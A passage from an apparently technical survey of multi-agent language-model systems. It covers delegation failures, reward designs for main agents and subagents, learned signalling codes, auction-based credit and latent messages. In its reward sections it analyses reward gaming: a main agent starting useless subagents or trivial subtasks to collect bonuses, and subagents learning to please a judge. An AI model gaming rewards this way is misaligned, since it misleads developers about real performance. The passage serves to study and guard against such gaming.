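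Missing checks did more measurable damage in Lyu and colleagues' long coding runs. Sometimes an edit to code that every input passes through made the program reject valid input, which broke features that had worked before. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 breakages with a traceable cause in team runs, and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs. In 14 of the 15 team cases, the agent ran its own tests after the edit, but none of them used an input that the edit had broken. One main agent made its program reject any string followed by a line break, then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs. Of the 30 long team runs, 2 ended with a program that wouldn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

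Main agents also have trouble combining their subagents' reports. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as main agents on 400 problems of eight kinds. The main agents could not use tools or solve the problems themselves, so they depended entirely on their subagents. A language model scored how well they divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. They were consistently worst at combining results, especially when the final product was a long text or a large table. The scores depend on a model's grading, and stronger models have appeared since.

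A wrong report does most harm when the main agent believes it. Anthropic tested this with an agent that chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. If no two briefs overlap, as in the cricket puzzle, the main agent gets no such warning.

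### Training only the main agent

Better instructions can prevent some of these failures. Developers can also train the agents, but then face the choice Minsky described between rewarding an agent for its own job and rewarding it for the success of the whole. The simplest way to avoid the choice is to train only the main agent.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the best-documented case. During training, the subagents are fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage, and the training program treats their reports as observations, much like pages from a web search. The Kimi team chose this design because the final result is a poor guide to what each subagent should change, and because training both levels together can be unstable.

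The main agent receives

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ is the score for the final result, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The parallelism term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the main agent for starting subagents, because otherwise it tends to fall back on doing everything itself. On its own, this term would invite reward gaming. The main agent could start dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do.

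The finish term $r_{\text{finish}}$ is meant to prevent this. *Kimi K2.5* labels it "sub-agent finish rate" and describes it as a reward for the successful completion of assigned subtasks, but the account of the reward does not explain how the training program decides when a subtask is complete. If any returned report counts, the main agent earns full credit for a subagent that returns a wrong answer. If something checks the answer, the term rewards real success, but the main agent could still raise its score by setting trivial subtasks. Kreidieh and colleagues' method, which added the worker's score to the manager's, had the same weakness.

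Both weights shrink to zero during training, which limits the damage. Suppose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ start at 0.3 and both extra terms range from 0 to 1. Early on, a failed run in which many subagents worked and all finished could earn 0.6, while a failed run without subagents would earn 0. The main agent therefore has a reason to practise delegation before it improves its results. By the end of training, both runs earn 0 because only the final result counts.

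The Kimi team also limits the time a run may take, measured in *critical steps*:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

At each stage $t$, the formula adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the main agent takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. Splitting the longest job between two subagents, with 15 steps each, lowers the count to 16. Adding a five-step subagent to the original three leaves the count at 31, so starting extra subagents doesn't by itself make a run look faster.

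On tasks that require gathering many separate facts, the trained system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which reflects both missing and wrong items, was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. These figures compare the whole system with a single agent, so they don't show how much each reward term contributed.

Yuan and colleagues also train only the main agent, a small model that directs larger ones. They add four rewards, each worth at most 1: one for a correct answer, one for the right format, one for using several subagents and tools, and one for keeping the run short and cheap. An efficient, correctly formatted run that gets the right answer without parallel work or a variety of tools earns 3 points, the same as a run that gets the wrong answer but full marks on the other three rewards. No weights in the formula shrink during training, so the bonus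 for delegation can still offset a wrong answer at the end of training.

The drawback of leaving the subagents unchanged is that they can't learn to write better reports or to work with the main agent's style of briefing. Wu and colleagues also point out that if developers later use the trained model in both roles, the main agent will be directing subagents that differ from the ones it practised with.

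### Giving every agent the team's reward

Joint training lets both levels improve together. Wu and colleagues mention two earlier methods of this kind, MATPO and WideSeek-R1. The easiest form rewards every agent according to the team's result.

The training program usually lets the team attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. If $R_j$ is the reward of attempt $j$, its *team advantage* is

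$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of all attempts at that question. Suppose the team is right in one attempt out of four. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training makes the text in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text in the others less likely.

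Under shared credit, every agent receives its team's advantage, whatever its own contribution. If a subagent in the cricket puzzle reported the wrong number of run-outs and the main agent caught the mistake, training would still make the wrong report more likely. It would also make another subagent's correct report of the match less likely if the main agent then added up the extras incorrectly.

Shared credit can nevertheless work well. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four identical agents with no main agent and no assigned roles. In one task, each agent received a secret number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete sorted list. The team reward was

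$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and tokens are the units of text a model writes. A team that succeeded with half its allowance earned 0.875. Each agent therefore had a reason to send its number to the others, but no reason to send it five times.

When each agent instead got a reward for its own success, the teams failed to coordinate. Jha and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma, because an agent uses tokens on a message that mainly helps its teammates. With the shared reward, teams with twice as many agents as in training solved more than 25 times as many coordination problems as the strongest alternative.

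The number task suits shared credit because the team succeeds only if every agent's number reaches the agent that submits the list, whereas a research team can succeed despite a bad report. The agents in the number task were also copies of one small model, so anything one of them learned was available to all. Earlier calculations for the table-laying robot were based on the assumption that each of its ten parts had to learn a different job, which is much harder with a single shared signal.

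### A judgement for each report

Wu and colleagues' own method, LEAD-RL, trains both levels but has a judge read each report first. The main agent and the subagents are one model with different instructions. The judge is a separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It receives the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and extracts from what the subagent's tools returned, but not the main agent's final answer.

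The judge labels a report *helpful* if it contains accurate, supported information that helps reach the correct answer, including by ruling out a plausible wrong candidate. A report is *harmful* if it makes a confident and seriously misleading claim. Everything else is *neutral*, such as an honest account of a search that found nothing, or a correct guess without evidence. The judge also gives its confidence, and if this is below 0.8, a helpful or harmful label becomes neutral.

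The label then controls how much of the team advantage $A$ reaches the subagent:

$$g(A) = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if the report is helpful} \\ A & \text{if it is neutral} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it is harmful} \end{cases}$$

| Team advantage | Helpful report | Neutral report | Harmful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The main agent always receives the full team advantage. For the subagents, the program multiplies the values in the table by a weight and divides them by the number of subagents in the run with nonzero values. The weight starts at 0.4 and later falls to 0.2. Suppose three reports are helpful, one is neutral and one is harmful. With a team advantage of +0.9, four subagents have nonzero values, and early in training each receives 0.4 × 0.9 / 4 = 0.09. With −0.6, only the subagents with the neutral and harmful reports have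 nonzero values, and each receives 0.4 × (−0.6) / 2 = −0.12. Starting more subagents therefore doesn't increase their total influence on training.

This gate can only withhold credit. A helpful report in a failed run gets 0, so the subagent avoids the penalty but learns nothing from its good work. If all four attempts at a question succeed, or all four fail, the team advantage is 0 and the labels make no difference. The gate also gives some protection against reward gaming. A subagent that learned to write reports the judge rates highly could avoid penalties, but it would gain positive credit only when the team got the right answer.

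Wu and colleagues compared four versions of one model on BrowseComp. The first had only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The other three started from that version and continued with reinforcement learning on the same questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
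| Main agent only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than shared credit and needed 24.5% fewer critical steps, although its reward contains no bonus for speed. Better reports may have saved the main agent some follow-up searches, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure this.

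Accuracy is only about one point higher than in the supervised version. Before this training, the model answered 58.0% of the questions correctly when it could use subagents, so the supervised stage accounts for 14.5 of the 15.5 points gained. The other two kinds of reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse. That is evidence against training only the main agent in this setting, but it doesn't test Kimi's method, which used a different model and different rewards.

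Wu and colleagues also ran LEAD-RL for longer, recording 60 updates for it and about 35 for each alternative. They chose the best version of each on the same validation questions. After 30 updates, LEAD-RL and shared credit both answered about 55% of the training questions correctly, but LEAD-RL needed 132 critical steps per question and shared credit needed 226. The evidence that LEAD-RL reduces critical steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

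The rates of helpful and harmful reports are even weaker evidence, because the table's labels follow the same rubric used in training. The rates would improve even if the subagents had only learned to get good labels from the judge. The experiment also doesn't test the two halves of the gate separately, so the benefit may come mostly from protecting helpful reports or mostly from denying credit to harmful ones.

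The judge needs the correct answer, so this training works only on questions with known answers. It suits the cricket puzzle but not a brief to find the most promising direction for a new drug, which has no reference answer. The agents don't need the judge or the answer after training. The judge also reads at most 8,000 characters of evidence per report, so it may not receive the passage that supports a claim.

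A label also doesn't measure how much a report contributed. A second survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), describes how to measure this. A program would restore the exact situation before the report arrived, continue from there many times with the report and many times with a substitute, and compare the average results. If the team succeeded in 14 of 20 continuations with the report and in 9 of 20 without it, the report would have raised the chance of success by about 25 percentage points. This takes a lot of computation and is often impossible when the agents work on live websites. Without such a comparison, Zhang considers a judge's opinion a stand-in for the report's real effect. Only 4 of the 56 methods at the centre of the survey deal with several agents.

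### Whether subagents are worth their cost

All this training assumes that delegation is useful. Lyu and colleagues tested this assumption on programming tasks in the coding products Codex and Claude Code. Their agents had to build whole programs, which hidden tests then scored. On ProgramBench, the agent could run a finished copy of the program it was rebuilding and compare outputs, while on NL2Repo it had only a written description. The table gives Codex's average share of hidden tests passed on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark.

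| Model and benchmark | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

With the same budget, a single agent did as well or better. The differences are also small compared with chance variation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same kind on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task. When the main agent used a cheaper model for its subagents, the team scored lower than a single agent and still cost more.

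Subagents helped more on hard tasks, so Lyu and colleagues looked for the reason there. Single agents often stopped as soon as their own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed. The researchers therefore added one sentence to a single agent's instructions, telling it to try out every part of the finished program first, record the results and check its own version against them. On the 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the results were:

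| Model | One agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered about three quarters of the average gain and raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. Its median gain was much smaller, though, at 1.3 points against 4.9 for subagents. The average depends on a few large improvements, such as a database tool on which a single agent went from 47% to 75%. The sentence did not help the later models much. GPT-6.1 Sol already works longer before it stops, so both the sentence and the subagents have less to add.

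Part of the benefit may come from starting with an empty context. Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours, then compared letting the agent continue its old conversation with starting a new one every three hours. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, but ended clearly ahead in only one. A subagent always starts with an empty context, but a single agent can do so too, without dividing the work.

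On one task, a program that displays differences between files, teams of agents stayed clearly ahead of a single agent in long runs, even at equal cost. The teams divided the code into modules, while the single agent kept nearly all of it in one file. Giving a single agent the same instructions about modules and testing closed at most a quarter of the gap at four hours. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a case study because it rests on one run of each kind.

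These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues'. Five cricket scorecards can be collected separately and combined in one table, but the parts of a program depend on each other in ways a brief can easily miss. The coding study also used commercial products whose makers, according to Zhang's first survey, don't disclose in their public documentation whether the models had any training in coordination. Delegation may not help an untrained main agent even in search. Before training, the model Wu and colleagues used scored 59.0% on BrowseComp working alone and 58.0% with subagents. After training, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents.

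The seven-point difference could still come partly from using more tokens. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Anthropic in which the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in a research team's performance. Wu and colleagues set the same budget for both conditions but report actual use only for the runs with subagents, about 337,000 tokens per question. A single agent that used that many might close some of the gap.

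## Coordinating without a common language: learned signals and prices

A main agent and its subagents can exchange briefs and reports because they all learned the same language beforehand. Dayan and Hinton argued that a worker doesn't need a shared language, because each command in their feudal maze got its meaning from consistent rewards. The manager also doesn't need to know in advance what its commands will lead to. It could observe a change in the world, later set that change as a goal, and reward the worker for achieving it.

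Minsky goes further in *Internal Communication*, another section of *The Society of Mind*. In his tower-building example, an agent called Add turns on two others, Get and Put, which do only what their wiring makes them do and don't need to understand what the signal means. He thinks it makes sense to talk about meaning only in a system large enough to have many meanings.

Minsky also argues that the signals of small parts are hard to translate because they have too few meanings. A word in a human language usually has several, and a translator can look for one that both languages share. But if one part only fetches blocks and another only keeps the body upright, their signals have no meaning in common. He thinks this is why people can't explain in words how they balance on a bicycle. In his view, people understand each other as well as they do because they share so much experience that a speaker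 only has to indicate which of the listener's existing thoughts to use.

### How a signal gets its meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described a simple model of communication in his book *Convention* (1969). A sender observes one of two states and sends one of two signals. A receiver observes only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both get a reward if the act fits the state.

Suppose the planner of the table-laying robot can see whether a fork or a knife is missing, but can only switch on a red or a blue lamp. The arm controller detects the colour and fetches a fork or a knife. At the start, neither colour stands for anything.

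A basic learning rule for this game uses urns. The planner has one urn for each missing item, and each urn contains a red ball and a blue ball. The controller has one urn for each colour of lamp, and each contains a fork ball and a knife ball. Both draw at random from the urn that fits their situation and act on the result. After a success, each puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind. After a failure, each just puts its ball back. Five rounds might go like this:

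| Round | Missing item | Lamp | Arm fetches | Reward | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fork | Red | Fork | 1 | 51.4% |
| 2 | Knife | Red | Fork | 0 | 51.4% |
| 3 | Knife | Blue | Knife | 1 | 55.6% |
| 4 | Fork | Red | Fork | 1 | 58.7% |
| 5 | Knife | Blue | Knife | 1 | 62.5% |

After round 5, the planner's urn for a missing fork contains three red balls and one blue, and the controller's urn for the red lamp contains three fork balls and one knife ball. The other two urns favour blue and the knife in the same proportion. If a fork is missing, the chance of success is

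$$\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.625$$

The second term covers the case where the planner picks the lamp it uses less often and the controller happens to fetch a fork anyway. Red now tends to mean "fork" because the first success came with the red lamp. If it had come with the blue lamp, the opposite code would have been more likely.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning to Signal* that this process reaches a perfect code with probability 1 when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Signaling Game* that with more states, the average reward still tends to rise, but the learners have a positive probability of settling on an incomplete code.

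Suppose a spoon can also be missing and the robot has a third, green lamp. The planner might end up using red for both forks and knives, and blue or green for spoons. If the three items are missing equally often, the arm is right every time about spoons and half the time about the others, so it succeeds in two thirds of the rounds. They would do better if green meant a missing knife, but neither has a reason to change alone, because the planner uses green only for spoons and the arm responds to green by fetching a spoon.

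A code can also be harder to learn when one item is missing much more often than the others. If the fork is the missing item nine times out of ten, an arm that always fetches a fork succeeds 90% of the time without using the lamp, so there is little pressure to develop a code. In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (2009), Barrett and Zollman found that learners that gradually discard old experience are more likely to reach a full code, because past partial success stops reinforcing a poor one.

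A feudal manager can prevent the incomplete code by giving the rewards itself. If it decides that a green lamp means "bring a knife" and rewards the arm for nothing else when the lamp is green, the arm will learn to bring a knife even if it fetched spoons before. In Lewis's game, both parts have to find the code at the same time from a shared reward.

### Learned codes and new partners

Neural networks can develop codes for harder problems. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues used a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order. The prisoners can communicate only through a light switch in the room. They all go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been in the room, but a wrong announcement loses the game.

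With three prisoners, all the communicating agents learned to use the switch well. With four, agents that shared one network and could pass corrections back through their messages during training learned fastest. Agents with separate networks that learned only by trial and error did no better than agents without a switch. A group of parts therefore may not find a code on its own, even if a simple one exists.

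A code that works may also be hard to extend to new cases. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to exchange symbols about 64 objects that differed in shape, colour and style. With a large set of symbols, the agents did almost perfectly on the objects they had trained on but got only about a quarter of the new ones right. They had no separate symbols for "red" and "square" that they could combine to describe a new red square. When the researchers cut the vocabulary to a minimum and removed one agent's memory of the earlier exchange, the agents got about three quarters of the new objects right.

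The main weakness of a learned code is that it may not work with a new partner. Suppose two planner-controller pairs each learn a perfect code for forks and knives, and an engineer then swaps their controllers. Half the time the codes happen to match. Otherwise they are opposites and every delivery is wrong, so the average success rate across many swaps is 50%, no better than guessing.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards and give each other a limited number of hints. One type of agent scored about 24 of 25 points with its training partner. When agents trained by the same method in separate runs played together, they scored about 2.5.

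Other-play changes the names of interchangeable things during training, for example by swapping the colours of the cards for one of the players. The agents then can't rely on an arbitrary rule such as "a hint about red means discard your oldest card". Combined with training the agents to predict their own cards, this raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 22. But it only works if the designer knows which names are interchangeable, and sometimes an arbitrary code is the only one available, as with the planner with two lamps, which has no natural colour for a fork.

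An engineer who replaces one part of a layered agent can also freeze the other parts and train the new one on their signaling code. Training is quick with two lamps, but slow with 1,900 orders about 20 objects unless the code has reusable pieces.

### Prices as messages

A price carries even less information than a lamp does, because it doesn't identify any state or act, but it can still guide a part towards useful work. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose parts buy and sell the right to act. Each part can make one kind of change to the world. At every step the parts bid for the present state, and the highest bidder makes its change, then sells the resulting state to the winner of the next auction. The idea goes back to John Holland's *bucket brigade* of 1985, in which each winner pays its bid to the previous winner.

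If part $i$ wins the auction at time $t$, its profit is

$$U_i = r + \gamma \max_k b^k_{t+1} - \max_{j \neq i} b^j_t$$

where $r$ is the reward from the environment, $b^k_{t+1}$ is part $k$'s bid in the next auction, $b^j_t$ is part $j$'s bid in the present one and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The winner therefore receives the highest bid from the next auction but pays only the second-highest bid from its own. Parts that lose the auction earn 0.

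Suppose a laid table needs a plate and a fork, and the robot earns a reward of 10 when both are in place. There are two fork parts, one that always succeeds and one that succeeds 80% of the time. A glass part can also bid for the empty table, but putting a glass down first makes the rest of the job harder. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the auctions might look like this:

| State of the table | Bids | Winner | Pays | Receives | Profit |
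|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Plate part 9, glass part 6 | Plate part | 6 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 3 |
| Plate down | Reliable fork part 10, clumsy fork part 8 | Reliable fork part | 8 | 10 | 2 |

No other part tells the plate part what to do or whether it succeeded, and it doesn't receive the reward of 10 directly. It only has to learn that a table with a plate on it sells for 10. If the fork were already in place, the same skill would finish the table and earn the 10 as a reward.

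*Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020), a shorter account of the work, contrasts this market with a command economy, in which all learning follows from one central objective. In the market, each part's reward is local, but the reward from the environment sets the prices. A part therefore can't profit for long from work that doesn't help earn the environment's reward, unlike Charles the salesman under Minsky's local scheme. If the firm can't deliver radios, the next part has no reason to pay for an order of them.

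### Why the second-highest bid sets the price

The market chooses well only if the bids reflect what the next state is worth. If the winner had to pay its own bid, the reliable fork part would make nothing by bidding 10. It would do better to bid 8.1, just above its rival's bid, and keep 1.9, but it would have to predict the rival's bid to do so.

Under a second-price rule, also called a Vickrey auction, if the rival bids 8, the fork part pays 8 whether it bids 9, 10 or 50. If it bids 7, it loses the auction and misses a profit of 2. If the rival bids 12, the part loses the auction with an honest bid of 10 and pays nothing, but with a bid of 13 it would win and pay 12, which is 2 more than the true value. Bidding the true value is therefore never worse than any other bid, and the part doesn't need a model of its rivals.

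The argument is weaker for a series of auctions, because the value of a state depends on later bids. Chang and colleagues prove that honest bids are a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no part gains by changing only its own bid. At this equilibrium, the part with the best action wins each auction. But there can be other equilibria. Suppose one part values a state at 1 and another at 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither gains by changing its bid.

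The second-price rule also creates money. In the example, the fork part pays 8 while the plate part receives 10 before discounting. If the fork part bid 100, it would still pay 8, but the plate part would receive 100 and learn that a table with a plate is worth far more than the finished job. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. The following rules differ in how they handle the gap:

| Rule | Reliable fork part bids | Fork part pays | Plate part receives before discounting |
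|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Credit-conserving | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| First-price | 8.5, for example | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Chang and colleagues' solution gives every part at least one clone with the same ability. Two reliable fork parts each bid 10, so the winner pays the plate part 10. Competition between clones also discourages bids that are far too high or too low.

In the simplest experiment, four parts could earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Parts with clones in a second-price auction learned to bid closest to these values and made the best choices. In a second experiment, the parts had to move along a row of six positions to earn 0.8 at the right-hand end. Without clones, bids under the first-price and credit-conserving rules fell almost to zero. Under the ordinary second-price rule, the part for moving left outbid the part for moving right, even when both had clones. The credit-conserving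 rule with clones learned fastest.

Chang and colleagues then used parts that already had whole skills, such as opening a door or walking to a coloured goal. After the agent had learned to reach the green goal, they moved the reward to the blue one. The market adapted much faster than a single policy choosing among the same skills. Fewer of its network weights changed, and by smaller amounts, which suggests that the agent mostly had to revise the affected parts' bids. Chang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and all the tasks were small.

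### Markets of language models

Clones remove the bubble but also the profit. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that nobody would enter their own agent in such a market, because its expected profit would be zero. Nor would the owner of a profitable agent want to copy it. This is a serious problem for a market of agents with different owners, but it matters less inside one robot, whose designer can copy every part and make them all participate.

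The market fails in a different way when there is no competition. If only one fork part exists, it can buy a table with a plate for almost nothing. The plate part then can't cover its costs and has no reason to place more plates. Gemp and colleagues confirmed this kind of collapse in a synthetic test.

They therefore study agents that can do similar jobs at different costs and with different reliability. They prefer the first-price rule, which needs no subsidy and passes more money back to earlier agents than the credit-conserving rule. Each agent bids its estimate of a state's value multiplied by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.85, the reliable fork part would bid 8.5, win, and keep 1.5. A small network learns the estimate and the factor, while the language model that does the work stays unchanged. The model doesn't set its own bids because language models judge their own costs and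 chances of success poorly.

Gemp and colleagues report that the agents stayed profitable and that the markets solved more tasks than centrally directed systems did. The tasks included mathematical reasoning and a synthetic news market. But the agents still relied on a common language, because they often sold each other texts, such as partial solutions, and a bidder has to understand a text to estimate its value. A price can replace a manager's orders, but each part still needs to read the state the previous part left.

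*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses prices mainly to select agents. Its agents are copies of one language model, each with its own instructions, a condition for when to act, and a fixed bid. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner and keeps any reward. Between tasks, every agent pays rent. The system replaces agents whose wealth is negative with corrected versions or with variations on rich agents. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals, so the system tries it at least once.

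On a set of mathematics problems, a group of such agents based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. The average was 43.9%, according to the project page, *Economy of Minds*. A single agent with the same model scored 51.9%, above the group's average, but it had no limit on output length, while each agent in the group wrote only short outputs.

The project page also gives results for a set of financial research questions when the researchers removed one element at a time:

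| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without variations on rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without replacements for bankrupt agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the average by only 4.5 points, while removing either source of new agents lowered it much more. In this system, then, money may serve mainly to decide which agents to keep, and less to decide which one acts next.

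### Auctions and votes among subagents

The parts in these markets all depend on one reward. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, instead treats an agent's different goals as subagents that bargain with each other. He has also proposed that they could use prediction markets to combine their beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle questions of value.

Ngo favors these mechanisms because averaging the subagents' opinions rewards exaggeration. Suppose one subagent rates plan A at 6 and plan B at 4, while another rates them at 3 and 7. Plan B wins with an average of 5.5 against 4.5. But if the first subagent claims 10 and 0, plan A wins with 6.5 against 3.5. In an auction, a subagent pays for the right to carry out its plan and then collects the resulting reward, so it loses money if it pays 10 for a plan that earns 6.

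An auction needs a reward to settle the bidders' accounts, but no reward can determine which values are right. For disagreements about values, Ngo suggests a random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. The ballot gives each an expected value of 0.5. If a compromise is worth 0.7 to each, both gain by moving their votes to it. However, they may start with extreme demands to win larger concessions.

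Ngo calls the coalitional view speculative and vague, and raises several objections to it. Simple subagents may have no awareness of their situation, in which case they can't bargain. A training program may change their goals without their consent. Nothing obvious forces a later version of the agent to keep an earlier version's agreements. And if many subagents influence every decision, the division of labour may break down, as it does in some large organisations.

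Critics also doubt that a coalition needs a special structure, because subagents that reach the best possible deal may behave just like one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their goals. Ngo answers that such a deal is fragile when the subagents can lie about what they want or back out later.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks the field lacks a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, such as companies made of departments. He wants a theory that describes a company and its employees as the same kind of object, lets them hold different beliefs, and lets one level have goals about another. For example, a company might want its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit compares this to the time before game theory, when military writers and gamblers each understood parts of strategy but had no common mathematics.

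A commenter on his post sketched a toy model of when a group counts as a single agent. In the model, a decision has a goal only if some set of beliefs and goals makes it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose the flip. Flipping can be the best choice for each player if each believes the other would exploit a fixed choice. But it can't be the single best choice for the pair, because some fixed combination, such as heads for one and tails for the other, would serve any shared goal at least as well. By this standard, the players have goals individually but not as a pair.

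Another reader objected that a human mind is poorly described as several agents, and that the components of future AI systems probably won't be very agent-like either. The objection seems right for a controller that only turns codes into movements. A third reader warned that rules that hold for small parts may not hold for the whole, as often happens in physics. Neither Ngo's nor Kulveit's programme has yet produced a theory precise enough to test against these objections.

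### When a message is worth its cost

Even parts with a common language may do better to stay silent if messages are expensive. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2004), in *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that decide whether to ask their teammates what they are doing. An agent asks if

$$Q(\text{ask}) - c > Q(\text{don't ask})$$

where each $Q$ is the reward the agent expects after that choice, before the cost of the message, and $c$ is the cost.

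Their test used two taxis on a grid of 25 squares. Passengers appeared at four stations, and if both taxis drove to the same passenger, one made a wasted trip. Suppose a pickup is worth 20 points, passengers are waiting at two stations, and the other taxi is equally likely to go to either. A taxi can expect 10 points without asking and 20 if it asks and then goes to the free station, so the message is worth up to 10 points. If the other taxi goes to the nearer station 90% of the time, a taxi that drives to the farther one without asking can expect 18 points, and the message is worth only 2.

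When messages carried no penalty, the taxis that could choose whether to ask eventually did as well as taxis that always shared their choices, though they learned more slowly because they had more to learn. Both groups carried more passengers than taxis that ignored each other. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan then raised the penalty for a message from 0 to 1, 5 and 10. As it rose, the results moved closer to those of taxis that never communicated, which indicates that the agents had learned to stop asking. Coordination also matters less when passengers arrive often, because a taxi that reaches a passenger too late may find that another has appeared.

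The level of detail at which agents coordinate matters too. In a simulated factory, four driverless vehicles increased output by sharing their choices about whole jobs. When they also coordinated their navigation choices, they learned much more slowly and did no better, partly because they could travel in only one direction.

These agents learned when to communicate but didn't have to learn what the messages meant. Each taxi answered with an item from a fixed list, such as fetching the passenger at the blue station or waiting, and both taxis divided the task in the same way.

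## Passing text or internal activations between language models

Two copies of one language model have the same weights, so one could send the other its internal activations, the numbers its network computes, instead of text. A message made of activations is called a *latent message*. Robot systems such as GR00T N1 already pass vectors between a planner and a controller that were trained together. Most of the methods below connect language models that were trained on text, not on exchanging activations.

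### What a written message leaves out

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The model's layers turn the embeddings of the text so far into further lists, called *hidden states*. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model that receives the text turns its tokens back into embeddings and passes them through its own layers.

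Suppose a planner is completing the order "put the fork to the … of the plate" and assigns a probability of 55% to "left" and 45% to "right". The finished order contains only "left", so the controller receives no information about how close the two probabilities were.

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 works on latent communication, estimates that one token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state has room for more than 40,000. This comparison exaggerates how much is lost by using text, because a message can have many tokens, as Liu acknowledges, and most of what a hidden state stores may be useless to the receiver. Picking one of the 1,900 orders about 20 objects takes only $\log_2 1900 \approx 11$ bits, less than a single token can carry. Text therefore rarely lacks room for the order itself, and is more likely to leave out the evidence behind it, the alternatives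 or an exact position.

A receiver that runs the same model as the sender could recompute the sender's hidden states if it got all of the sender's input and output as text. But recomputing them takes time, and a brief is meant partly to spare the receiver from processing all that text. The sender also has to generate its message one token at a time before the receiver can use it.

### Averaged embeddings and hidden states

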